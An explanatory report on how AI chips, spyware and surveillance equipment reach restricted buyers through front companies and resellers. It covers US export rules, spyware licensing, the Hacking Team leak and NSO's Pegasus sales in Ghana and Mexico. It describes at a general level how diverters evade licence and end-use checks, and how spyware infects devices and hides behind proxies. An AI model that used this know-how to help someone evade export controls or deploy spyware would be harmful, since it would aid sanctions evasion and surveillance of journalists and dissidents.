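# Diversion of AI chips, spyware and surveillance systems through front companies

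## What diversion is and how the controls against it work

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, use or country that the exporter's licence or the law does not allow. The controlled items in this report are chips that train and run large AI models, spyware (software that breaks into a phone or computer without the owner's consent), and surveillance equipment such as networked cameras. Governments require exporters to apply for a licence before selling these items to certain buyers, and refuse some buyers outright. A refused buyer can try to get the items by having someone else order them, usually a company with a clean record in a country that does not arouse suspicion.

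Nobody seriously disputes any longer that AI chips are being diverted. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". It is harder to establish how many are smuggled, by what route, and how much the sellers know.

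### One sale, from factory to hidden buyer

In an invented example, an American manufacturer builds 200 servers with eight AI chips in each. A company in China wants them but cannot get a licence. To keep the example simple, none of the countries along the way requires a licence of its own.

The manufacturer sells to a wholesale distributor it has supplied for years. It knows the distributor's address and payment record, and perhaps the name of the distributor's intended customer. US law requires the manufacturer to determine how the regulations classify the servers, whether exporting them to the destination requires a licence, and whether anyone it knows to be involved appears on a government list. If something about the order looks wrong, the manufacturer has to ask about it before shipping.

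The distributor sells to a front company, which buys or ships goods under its own name to hide the real buyer. This one says it is building a data centre, and it may do some real business to make itself more convincing. A front company with little or no staff, premises or trade of its own is also a shell company, but many front companies are not. The distributor sees a registration number, a website, a payment that clears and an end-use certificate, which is a signed statement of who will use the servers, where and for what. US rules bind the distributor even if it is a foreign firm, so it must make the same checks. The manufacturer, one step further from the buyer, sees at most a copy of the certificate.

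The front company then hires a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport. The forwarder sees crates, a declared value and a delivery address. It is not allowed to move goods if it knows this will lead to a violation, but it has no particular reason to wonder whether there is a data centre at the address. The crates pass through a port in a third country, which is called transshipment and is mostly ordinary trade. In this case the destination changes at the port and the servers go on to China.

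The end user, the company that ultimately runs the servers, knows about the whole arrangement but has not signed any of the paperwork. Neither the manufacturer nor the distributor ever held a document naming the end user.

Name screening failed in this sale because none of the names screened was on a restricted list. A site visit could have stopped the sale, because 1,600 such chips need about two megawatts of power and the front company had no building that could supply it. Officials sometimes make such visits, which exporters call end-use checks, before or after shipment to confirm that the end user exists and has the item.

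Real chains often have more intermediaries. A reseller obtains a product and sells it on, often repackaged or with training and support. A broker links seller and buyer, or buys one component and sells it on, for a fee or a markup. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, an issue brief on the spyware trade based partly on anonymous interviews with people in it, makes the same distinction. It says brokers typically deal in a single component, such as a software flaw that lets an attacker in, and may sell to another broker rather than to a government. Resellers, it says, bundle products, adapt them to local conditions and often operate from countries with light regulation. The brief also describes some countries as "stepping stone" jurisdictions, where permissive rules make it easy to bring a product in and send it onward. Reselling and brokering are not improper in themselves, but a reseller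 becomes a diverter when the goods go to somebody the licence or the law rules out.

### The tests an export can fail

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American export controls on civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) under the Export Administration Regulations. An export can break these rules on any one of three grounds: what the item is and where it is going, who receives it, or what the recipient will do with it.

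The exporter looks up the item's classification number and checks it against the destination country. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. China is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Intangible items can be classified too. A January 2025 rule gave a classification number to certain model weights, the learned values that make up an AI model, though BIS never enforced it and has since removed it.

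The end-user test depends mainly on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign persons and companies that may not receive controlled US items without a licence. Officials from several departments vote on whom to add. Each entry sets out which items need a licence and how BIS will treat an application. For many names, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the regulations, and applications face a presumption of denial, meaning that officials start by assuming they will refuse. The list can therefore block goods that would otherwise need no licence. It includes Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware.

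The Entity List identifies companies by name, so it does not automatically cover a new company set up under a different name. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close that gap with a rule that extended the restrictions to firms that listed companies own by half or more. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule that November, during a trade truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a listed owner is a warning sign for the seller, but it does not by itself extend the restrictions to the subsidiary.

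Advanced chips have a stricter ownership rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary of the changes that took effect on 17 November 2023, lists a worldwide licence requirement based on company headquarters among the measures against circumvention. The requirement covers any buyer whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later moved the requirement into another rule, which it stopped enforcing in May 2025, and some exporters came to doubt whether the requirement still applied. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that a licence is necessary even where the buyer itself is outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, another law firm's note,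 interprets the guidance to mean that the requirement had applied without a break since 2023. The ownership rule works well against a Chinese company's openly owned subsidiary in Singapore, but much less well against a front company whose registered owner is a local resident with no Chinese parent on paper.

Under the end-use test, whether an item needs a licence depends on what it will be used for. Items for weapons programmes and certain military and supercomputing uses need a licence whoever the buyer is. Since November 2026, items for large data centres that rent computing power to Chinese-owned firms have needed one too.

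### What counts as knowing

Several of the end-use controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge", which the regulations define broadly. It covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so. Officials may infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a salesman does not protect himself by telling a customer "don't tell me where they're going".

BIS publishes a list of red flags, which are circumstances that oblige a seller to stop and inquire. For example, the customer may be reluctant to discuss the end use, or the product may not fit the customer's line of business. The buyer may turn down installation and training that a real user would want, or offer cash for something that normally sells on credit. A freight forwarder may be listed as the final destination. A red flag does not prove diversion, and the seller may go ahead if the explanation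 is satisfactory. Otherwise, the seller must hold the shipment or take the matter to BIS.

Knowledge also affects the punishment. BIS can fine a company for shipping without a required licence even if it made an honest mistake. Prosecutors must prove that a defendant acted wilfully to obtain a prison sentence, which can be up to 20 years for each violation.

US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, over possible diversion to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the defence of Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, is that the company did not know, and that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told it. Huang has also blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising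 Senate grilling* (2026). Both statements may well be true, but a seller has less to answer for if it learns less, and a long supply chain makes it easier to learn less. The rule on wilful avoidance exists to counter that incentive, but it is hard to use because a prosecutor has to show what somebody chose not to find out.

### Why US rules follow a chip abroad

American export controls, unlike most, still apply after goods have left the country. A shipment from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and it can need a US licence just as the original export did. So can a transfer to a new user within the same foreign country. In the invented sale, the distributor's delivery and the onward shipment to China both fall under US rules, although no American company takes part in either.

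The legal basis depends on where the item is made. Goods of US origin stay under the regulations wherever they are. Foreign-made goods come under them if they contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually a quarter by value. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan and neither basis fits them well, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers an item made abroad if it was produced with American technology or software, or if the plant that made it depends on American equipment, as all advanced chip factories do. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert on the November rule, notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this provision for advanced chips while scrapping much else.

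That gives the United States jurisdiction over nearly every advanced AI chip, but it is hard to enforce abroad. BIS cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia without Malaysian help, and a company with no American assets, staff or suppliers has little to fear from an American fine. The same November rule now requires exporters to get a licence for most shipments of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. American officials can therefore refuse a shipment before the chips are sent.

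### How governments license spyware

Spyware has no equivalent of BIS. The closest thing to a common standard is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, and each writes the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the members added two kinds of surveillance technology. One entry covers systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole network. The other covers the equipment and software used to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences to take data or change how the device runs. The entry excludes the intrusion software itself, the code installed on the victim's phone, because otherwise anyone who carried an infected phone across a border would be exporting a controlled item.

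Wassenaar has no court and no inspectors, and no member can veto another's sale. Everything depends on the national licence.

In the European Union, Regulation 2021/821 has governed these exports since September 2021. It carries over the Wassenaar entries and adds a catch-all for unlisted surveillance items. If an exporter learns through its own checks that a buyer intends to use such an item for internal repression or serious human rights violations, it must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. This is another knowledge test with the same weakness, since an exporter that makes few checks is unlikely to find much it has to report.

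National authorities issue the licences. In Italy, the economic development ministry did this until 2020, and a unit of the foreign ministry does it now. An Italian company can apply for an individual licence, which covers one end user or consignee, or a global licence, which can cover many customers or countries. A global licence saves companies and officials time, but officials look less closely at each sale.

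Israel, home to several of the best-known spyware firms, is outside Wassenaar but follows its control lists. Under a 2007 law, a company needs a marketing licence from the defence ministry before it may pitch to a foreign customer, and an export licence for the sale. The government's stated policy is to approve such exports only to other governments, for use against terrorism and serious crime.

Chip diversion usually involves naming a false end user, but a spyware licence often names a real police force or intelligence service. The problem is then how the agency uses the product, or whether an intermediary in a third country has turned the licensed sale into a different one.

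### Which chips need a licence for China in December 2026

The US has required licences for advanced AI chips going to China since October 2022. It measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip needs a licence if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a lower TPP but high performance for its area. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16), more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

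Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to export advanced AI chips to China with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lifted that presumption for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and its nearest rival, AMD's MI325X, fall below both limits. The change excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

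| Chip and transaction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 class or slower, shipped from the US to an end user in China | Licence required; BIS decides case by case if the exporter gives the required certifications |
| The same chips, re-exported to China from a third country or transferred within China | Licence required; presumption of denial |
| The same chips, for a Chinese-owned company outside China | Licence required; presumption of denial |
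| Faster chips, such as Blackwell | Licence required; presumption of denial |
| Chips below the control thresholds | No licence, unless the end user or end use triggers one |

The certifications require an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample of each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or four other countries. Because the chips come from Taiwan, they must enter the United States for testing before they can be exported. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links this detour to a 25% import tariff, through which the US government collects the share of revenue that President Trump announced in December 2025.

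By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to congressional figures in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

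Deliveries were much slower than approvals. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that a Commerce official told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. China also required import licenses, which it granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, with most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy to stay outside the mainland. Sales then picked up, and *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a Reuters report, puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, around a tenth of the number approved.

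In mid-November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. The licensing policy has not changed, so H200s can still lawfully go to China if BIS grants a licence.

### Why governments restrict these things, and why some think they should not

The main argument for controlling chips is military. Advanced AI models can help with weapons design, intelligence and cyberattacks. Training one takes a great many chips, and the best chips come from a supply chain that the United States can restrict. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, speaking of a race in which "there will be a winner", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, objecting to the Chinese military using American AI technology against Americans. Scott and Warren agree on little else about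 the subject. The argument for controlling spyware is partly about human rights, since governments have used it on journalists and opposition politicians, and partly about security, since it may next be used on a country's own diplomats.

The controls face serious objections. They cost companies money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after Washington restricted the H20, a chip it had designed to fit the earlier rules. The controls also annoy allies. The Trump administration dropped its predecessor's worldwide licensing scheme after protests from industry and partner countries, according to Morrison Foerster. When BIS proposed its version of the 2013 Wassenaar spyware entries in 2015, security researchers pointed out that it would also restrict the tools they use to test defences and report flaws. BIS withdrew the draft, and the Wassenaar members later narrowed the entries.

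Huang has gone further and called the chip controls a failure because they hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers and fund their improvement. There is some support for this. By August, James judged that the H200 had arrived too late, with Chinese chips already taking the market. But Beijing was also rationing the imports that Washington had allowed, which suggests that it wants its own chip industry whatever the United States does. Smuggling also continues, and buyers would be unlikely to pay a front company's markup and risk losing the shipment if local chips did the job as well at the scale they need.

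Smuggling can be cited both for and against the controls, because it shows that they restrict supply and that buyers can evade them. If enough chips get through, the controls burden honest sellers and achieve very little. Whether this is true of the current chip controls depends on how many chips are smuggled, which nobody observes directly.

### The evidence and its biases

People who divert goods do not publish accounts of how they do it. The Atlantic Council found little public information about spyware intermediaries beyond leaked documents, investigative reporting and occasional acts of transparency. Chip diversion has produced more court cases and fewer leaks, and these kinds of evidence have different gaps.

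| Evidence | What it captures well | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked company files | One firm's dealings in full, including prices and private doubts | The firm that lost its files may not be typical |
| Court and procurement records | Contracts, payments and sworn statements | Governments withhold the sensitive parts, and litigants choose what to file |
| Company registers and interviews | Owners, directors and links between firms | Registers can list stand-in owners, and interviewees have interests of their own |
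| Regulators' case files | Official findings about named companies | Agencies pick their targets, and settlements leave facts out |
| Criminal cases | Methods, messages and money in detail | They show only those caught, and a charge is one side's account |
| Estimates of volume | The possible scale of the whole trade | Small changes in assumptions move the total a great deal |
| Inspections | Whether the goods were there on the day | Officials visit few sites, often with notice and the host's consent |

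## Leaked company files: Hacking Team and its resellers

Hacking Team was a company in Milan that sold spyware to governments. In July 2015 a hacker copied and published its internal files, so outsiders know more about its sales than about those of almost any other spyware firm.

Hacking Team's main product was Remote Control System, which police forces and intelligence services secretly installed on a target's computer or phone. *Mapping Hacking Team's "Untraceable" Spyware* (2014), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, says the software could copy files, record Skype calls, emails and typed passwords, and switch on the webcam and microphone. Because it took the data on the device, encrypting a message before sending it gave no protection. To install it, the customer either tricked the target into opening a disguised file or used an exploit, which is code that takes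 advantage of a bug in ordinary software such as Microsoft Word.

The hacker announced the leak on 5 July through Hacking Team's own Twitter account. The files came to about 400 gigabytes and included contracts, invoices, source code, a client list and more than a million emails. Tullett (2015) pointed out in *Hacking Team failed to crack SA* that the hacker could have altered the files before releasing them. The chief executive, David Vincenzetti, called the material outdated but did not deny that it was real.

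Evidence from outside the leak supports the files' authenticity. Hacking Team marked each customer's copy of the spyware with a code, and Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that a Citizen Lab researcher had found such codes in most of the samples he had collected over the years. South Korea's intelligence service admitted to lawmakers that it was a customer. American procurement records that were public before the leak match the files' information on sales in the United States. This evidence makes large-scale forgery very unlikely, though it doesn't rule out the occasional doctored invoice.

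The files have more serious limits. They stop in July 2015 and record only what people put in writing. *Hacking Team hacked*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, found that many exchanges with contractors in Pakistan ended abruptly or moved to phone calls and private meetings. The files also mainly concern one firm. They include some information about competitors, and Motherboard's *Researchers Find ‘Impossible to Trace’ Spyware in 32 Countries* describes how they helped researchers identify customers of a rival product, FinFisher. But they contain little or nothing on companies that neither dealt with Hacking Team nor competed with it.

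### How the leak compared with Citizen Lab's scans

Citizen Lab had tried to identify the customers from outside the company seventeen months before the leak. This was difficult because the spyware sent stolen data to each government through a chain of proxies, which are servers that forward traffic, in several countries. Hacking Team advertised this arrangement as "untraceable".

The researchers worked out how the company's servers typically responded to a request, then searched public archives of internet scans for machines that responded the same way. Some of these machines presented identical security certificates, which suggested they served the same customer. One such group had servers in Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States.

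To find where a chain ended, the researchers used a quirk of older operating systems, which number all the packets of data they send in one sequence. Anyone can query such a server twice and compare the numbers on its replies to see whether it sent anything else in between. The researchers suspected that the endpoint was a server in Mexico, so they waited until it was idle, queried it, sent a request to one of the four proxies, and queried the Mexican server again. A gap in the numbering meant that the request had reached Mexico. They repeated the test more than ten times. To check that the Mexican server was not itself passing traffic on, they confirmed that its replies had consecutive numbers and took no longer than those of neighbouring machines.

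Citizen Lab named 21 governments as suspected customers. It traced most of them through their servers and inferred a few, such as Oman and the United Arab Emirates, from the spyware's targets. In letters to Human Rights Watch in March 2015, Hacking Team (2015) dismissed the resulting map as inaccurate.

After the leak, Citizen Lab (2015) reported that the files confirmed all 21 countries it had named. *Surveillance company Hacking Team exposed*, a press release from the campaign group Privacy International, lists 36 customer countries, including 20 of the 21. The exception is Turkey, but The Intercept (2015), an American news outlet, found the Turkish National Police in the company's client records. The scans had therefore produced no false positives but missed 16 countries on the list. Some of the 16 may have become customers too late for the scans to detect, and others may have used newer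 servers, on which the numbering test does not work.

A scan cannot show which agency bought the spyware, what it paid or who arranged the sale. For Sudan, Citizen Lab could say only that a server had been active between December 2012 and January 2014.

### The sale to Sudan

Sudan was under a UN arms embargo because of the war in Darfur. According to The Daily Dot, Hacking Team made its offer to Sudan's National Intelligence and Security Service on 1 June 2012. ITPro's *Hacking Team data leak 'reveals links to Sudan and Russia'* dates the contract to 29 June and an invoice to 5 September. The agency paid €960,000 in two equal transfers, and Motherboard places the second in September. The contract and invoice named Sudan, and the sale did not go through a front company. The server that Citizen Lab later detected had first appeared three months after the second payment.

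In January 2014 a Hacking Team engineer trained the Sudanese officers and complained that 90% of them had trouble even typing a username. The following month Citizen Lab published its findings, and Privacy International asked the UN panel of experts on the Sudan embargo to investigate. The Intercept dates the panel's first questions to June 2014, while Motherboard dates the inquiry's start to September. Hacking Team cut off the service on 24 November 2014. It did not reply to the panel until January 2015, when it said that it was not currently selling to Sudan.

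That was accurate at the time, but it did not cover earlier sales. When the panel asked about those, the company replied that its software was not a weapon and that its past business was confidential. Internally, a lawyer advising the company argued that the embargo should no more apply to it than to "a sandwich vendor". The panel disagreed, writing in March 2015 that the software was well suited to military electronic intelligence and might fall under the embargo. Motherboard counted five times that the UN repeated its question without getting an answer. The last letter set a deadline of 30 June, and the hacker published the invoice five days later.

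The documents prove the sale and the evasion, but not that the sale was illegal. Marietje Schaake, a member of the European Parliament, argued that it broke UN sanctions, but the Council on Foreign Relations commentary that reported her view does not settle the question. The Wassenaar controls on spyware equipment did not cover the contract because they came eighteen months later.

### Who stood between Hacking Team and its customers

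Hacking Team had publicly denied selling through "independent agents", but Motherboard found a large network of them in the leaked files. Under the company's written *Partner Policy*, a reseller bought the system and sold it on at an agreed markup, while a consultant took a fee for arranging a direct sale. Both had to begin by naming the government agency that wanted the product. The agency then had to sign a licence agreement and an end-user statement.

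Partners who followed these rules would always give Hacking Team the end user's name, but the name could be false, as it was in South Korea. Citizen Lab's *What We Know About the South Korea NIS's Use of Hacking Team's RCS* (2015) reconstructs the deal from the emails. Nanatech, a telecoms supplier, approached Hacking Team in August 2010 on behalf of an unnamed client. When Hacking Team pressed for a name, Nanatech said the client was an army research team and added, "I think you don't have to worry about it." A year later it named the client as the "5163 Army Division". The postal address Nanatech supplied belonged to the real customer, the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's main spy agency, which reportedly used the division's name as a cover.

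The paperwork was otherwise in order. Two representatives of the customer visited Milan in November 2011, and one of them signed the licence under the name Sunny Han. The "5163 Army Division" certified delivery of a €390,000 system that could monitor ten devices at a time. Hacking Team kept calling the customer the South Korean army, and Citizen Lab found no sign that Nanatech ever corrected it. An internet search for the address might have exposed the cover name. But Hacking Team had already accepted a vaguer answer, and the customer was in a hurry to spend its budget before 20 December.

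In the United States, an intermediary hid Hacking Team's role from the public, though Hacking Team knew who the customers were. Motherboard's *The DEA Has Been Secretly Buying Hacking Tools From an Italian Company* found that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had signed a $2.4 million contract with Cicom USA on 20 August 2012. The Army had placed a $350,000 order with the same firm in 2011. Cicom had the same Annapolis address as Hacking Team's American office, and the two had shared a phone number. When Motherboard asked whether this was a coincidence, Hacking Team's spokesman laughed and declined to explain.

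The Intercept (2015) found from the leaked emails that Cicom's general manager had been a consultant under contract to Hacking Team since 2012, and that the FBI had also bought through Cicom. The emails also make it less clear who the end user was. The DEA used the system mainly with the Colombian police, and under the plan described to Hacking Team, American officials would administer it while "the locals" collected the data. Even a contract that names the real buyer may not identify everyone who will use the product.

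The customers of four other intermediaries are fairly clear from the files. The details on Egypt come from Daily News Egypt's *Egypt’s purchase of hacking software documented in new leaks*, and the price in Panama comes from *Hacking Team's Reach in the Americas*, an explainer by AS/COA, a business association.

| Intermediary | End users in the files | Evidence of the sale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
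| NICE Systems, Israel | Uzbekistan's National Security Service, Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency, Nigeria's Bayelsa State | Hacking Team's client spreadsheet of 3 June 2015 gives NICE as the sales channel | Motherboard |
| Robotec, with offices in Miami | Agencies in Colombia, Ecuador, Costa Rica and Panama | Panama's presidential security office made the first payment on a three-year, $750,000 contract in 2011 | Motherboard; AS/COA |
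| Al Fahad Smart Systems, United Arab Emirates | Morocco's defence council and domestic spy agency | Invoices refer to both agencies | The Intercept |
| GNSE Group, Egypt | Egypt's Ministry of Defence | GNSE is the purchaser on a €58,000 invoice of January 2012 | Daily News Egypt |

These accounts leave little doubt that Hacking Team knew which governments it was supplying, though they do not name the people who signed. The company asked much less about how those governments would use its product. BuzzFeed News' *These Two Companies Are Helping Governments Spy On Their Citizens* examined emails about a sale that NICE and Hacking Team were pursuing in Uganda. Nobody in the emails asked how the government would use the software, although newspapers that month were reporting on its surveillance of human rights groups.

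The evidence is weaker for RCS Lab, an Italian surveillance company whose name is unrelated to Remote Control System. The Atlantic Council states that RCS Lab facilitated sales of Hacking Team's products to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. Lookout (2022), a security company that also drew on the leaked correspondence, says only that RCS Lab was a reseller from 2012 and "engaged with" military and intelligence agencies in those three countries and four others. Neither account identifies a contract or a signatory.

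None of the three countries is on the customer list that Privacy International published. Dawn could not establish whether anyone in Pakistan was using the spyware. The Intercept (2015) found that a Hacking Team representative was still giving a demonstration in Bangladesh in May 2015, to a paramilitary force that Human Rights Watch has called a death squad. This looks more like years of sales pitches than completed sales. RCS Lab later had its own spyware, which Lookout named Hermit and found in use in Kazakhstan in 2022.

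VASTech, a South African maker of interception equipment, is a similar case. The Atlantic Council reports that VASTech connected Hacking Team with "local customers", but Tullett found no South African agency that had bought anything. The police tested the product and recommended buying it in 2011, and the proposal then stalled with senior management. Hacking Team knew the names of several interested officials, but apparently no contract was ever drawn up.

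### What Hacking Team could do after a sale

Hacking Team told Human Rights Watch that it could suspend support for a customer that misused the product, "which quickly renders it ineffective". The leaked files support this claim. Customers depended on the company for new exploits, because software makers keep fixing the bugs that old ones rely on. The company also controlled how the exploits were used. A customer sent it a document or link that might interest the target, and Hacking Team added the exploit and sent it back. The attack then ran from Hacking Team's servers. The licence capped the number of devices a customer could monitor at once, and South Korea paid €57,600 to add ten.

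This arrangement let the company see more of its customers' work than it admitted. Its servers logged the IP address of each person who clicked on a link, and often the phone's model and language. When the South Korean customer worried that the documents it sent might reveal its targets, Hacking Team replied that it kept no information about such files, but Citizen Lab found many of these documents in the leak.

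Hacking Team could also intervene directly. An internal document titled "Crisis Procedure" described how to trace a stray copy of the spyware to a customer and shut down the customer's proxy. The source code included a script that disabled a customer's data-collection server until somebody restarted it. Motherboard reported that customers did not know about this, or about the company's routine scans of their servers. After the leak, Vincenzetti maintained that the company could not see what its customers did.

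Hacking Team could have used these powers to stop a customer at almost any time, but it seldom did. In 2013, after *Wired* linked the spyware to an attack on an American citizen, Vincenzetti considered dropping the Turkish police. The police denied any involvement and were still customers in 2015.

Hacking Team temporarily suspended Ethiopia's service in 2015, after Citizen Lab found for a second time that somebody had used the spyware against Ethiopian journalists in the United States. The company asked the Ethiopian agency for an explanation, and the agency replied that one target was a terrorist leader rather than a journalist. The executives seem to have accepted this. Their concern was that the agency had exposed the product by reusing an email address. The operations manager favoured closing the account over this "reckless and clumsy" use, but noted that €700,000 was "a relevant sum".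 The company restored the service and offered a new contract with extra training, which could bring in hundreds of thousands of euros more.

Hacking Team permanently ended Sudan's service under pressure from the Italian government. In autumn 2014 the economic development ministry froze all of the company's exports, citing information about their possible use for internal repression. Vincenzetti calculated that the company could last four months, as it had about €2 million and was spending €500,000 a month. During negotiations with the ministry, the company's chief operating officer described Sudan as the most sensitive country under discussion and as "unofficially suspended", and the company cut off Sudan's service that same month.

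The freeze could have closed Hacking Team within months, but other parts of the Italian state used its product and wanted to keep it. The company appealed for help to its Italian customers, including the military police and the prime minister's office, and the ministry revoked the freeze in November. The company and the ministry then began to discuss a global licence covering the Wassenaar countries, in place of the case-by-case approvals that officials had first proposed.

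Hacking Team now trades as Memento Labs. According to the Atlantic Council, its chief executive said in 2025 that a client had misused outdated versions of its malware. The Council takes this as a sign that vendors can lose control of their products once intermediaries are involved, but the reported statement blames a client and does not mention a reseller. Vendors also have an incentive to blame clients when their spyware is discovered. If the statement is true, withholding updates did not stop the client from using its existing copy. Old spyware is easier to detect and works on fewer devices, but it can still infect targets who have not updated their software.

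## Court and procurement records: how governments bought Pegasus through intermediaries

NSO Group is an Israeli company whose main product, Pegasus, can take over a phone without the owner opening a file or tapping a link. Nobody has published NSO's internal files as a hacker did Hacking Team's, so most of the evidence about its sales comes from outside the company. A Ghanaian court examined one purchase in detail, Mexican administrations released documents on others, and WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, has been suing NSO in California since 2019. These records contain detailed evidence of who paid and who signed, but much less about what Israel had approved.

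NSO claims to deal only with governments, according to ThePrint's *NSO Group of Pegasus fame on US trade blacklist*. In a letter to the US secretary of state, quoted by The Intercept (2023), NSO's side argued that Israel treats Pegasus as a defence article and makes its own assessment of human rights risks in other countries. If so, selling through a reseller should do little harm, because Israeli officials would still know which government was buying. Outsiders have few ways to check this. The Atlantic Council found no concrete details about customers or supply chains in the transparency report NSO published in 2025.

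### Ghana's purchase through Infraloks

The fullest public account of a Pegasus sale is the judgment of the High Court of Justice, Accra, in *The Republic vrs Eugene Baffoe Bonnie* (2020). On 17 December 2015 William Tevie, director-general of Ghana's telecoms regulator, the National Communications Authority, signed a contract with George Oppong, managing director of a local company, Infraloks Development Limited. Infraloks was to obtain Pegasus from NSO and resell it to the regulator. The contract described the regulator as the end user.

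A telecoms regulator has no obvious need for spyware. According to the prosecution's case, as summarised by the Ghanaian news site Graphic Online, the government wanted to listen to terrorism suspects but the national security apparatus did not have the money. NSO's price was $6 million, and Infraloks charged another $2 million for arranging the deal.

The purchase did not appear in the regulator's budgets for 2015 and 2016 or in its board minutes, which its head of legal affairs produced as evidence. Tevie could approve up to 100,000 cedis on his own authority, far less than the contract required. The finance director, Isaac Ani, testified that Tevie and the board's chairman, Eugene Baffoe-Bonnie, called him to a meeting in early February 2016 and said the regulator would contribute $4 million. Ani asked for a written request from the National Security Council Secretariat, the office that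 supposedly needed the equipment. He said Tevie told him to start processing the payment while they obtained one.

The letter that eventually arrived was dated 24 February and asked for $8 million. Salifu Osman, the deputy national security coordinator, signed it. He also sat on the board of the regulator that received the request. A colonel from the secretariat testified that the secretariat had no copy of the letter and no record of sending it. Its serial number belonged to a different letter, about putting a transceiver in Accra's Independence Square.

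The regulator paid $4 million to Infraloks, which sent NSO $1 million, a sixth of the price the prosecution gave. The prosecution alleged that the defendants kept the other $3 million for themselves, and said the state had recovered $1 million of it from Oppong after the matter came to light.

The equipment did reach Ghana. Henry Kanor, a senior engineer at the regulator, testified that he was told to inspect it on arrival and that it belonged to the secretariat. The waybill listed the consignees as the National Security Adviser and Oppong. Six Israelis then installed it in a private house, and Baffoe-Bonnie told Kanor that the installation had succeeded.

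The evidence therefore gives at least three accounts of who the end user was. The contract named the regulator, the regulator's engineer understood it to be the secretariat, and the waybill pointed to the National Security Adviser and a businessman. The judgment's account of Kanor's evidence does not identify the installers' employer. If they worked for NSO, the company had good reason to notice that its product was being installed somewhere other than the telecoms regulator's offices.

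The court convicted three officials in May 2020. The Times of Israel's *Ghana jails 3 ex-government officials for spyware deal with Israel's NSO Group* reports that Tevie and Osman got five years in prison and Baffoe-Bonnie, who had made $200,000 from the deal, got six. It says they appeared to be the first officials anywhere imprisoned for doing business with NSO. The Ghana News Agency's *NCA former Board Chairman, two others jailed over cyber security equipment* reports that the judge found Tevie and Osman had acted recklessly but had not directly profited. The judge acquitted Oppong, whose company had made the purchase possible, and ordered the attorney general to recover assets worth $3 million from the convicted men.

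All seventeen charges concerned money and public office, including stealing, breaking procurement law and causing financial loss to the state. NSO was not a defendant. The trial proves that a reseller acted as an intermediary between NSO and a state buyer, and that officials evaded Ghana's spending rules to pay the reseller. Since nobody was on trial for an export offence, the verdict does not settle whether the Israeli licence named the right user, or any user. It also leaves open whether anyone in Ghana later used the system to spy on people.

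### Mexico's ten resellers

Government buyers in Mexico routinely used intermediaries. The Atlantic Council identified ten companies that resold or brokered spyware there, some since at least 2011. Mexican government documents show that government buyers obtained Pegasus through these companies. The contracts appear to have been misleading, so a reader would not have learned that the product was Pegasus or that NSO had made it.

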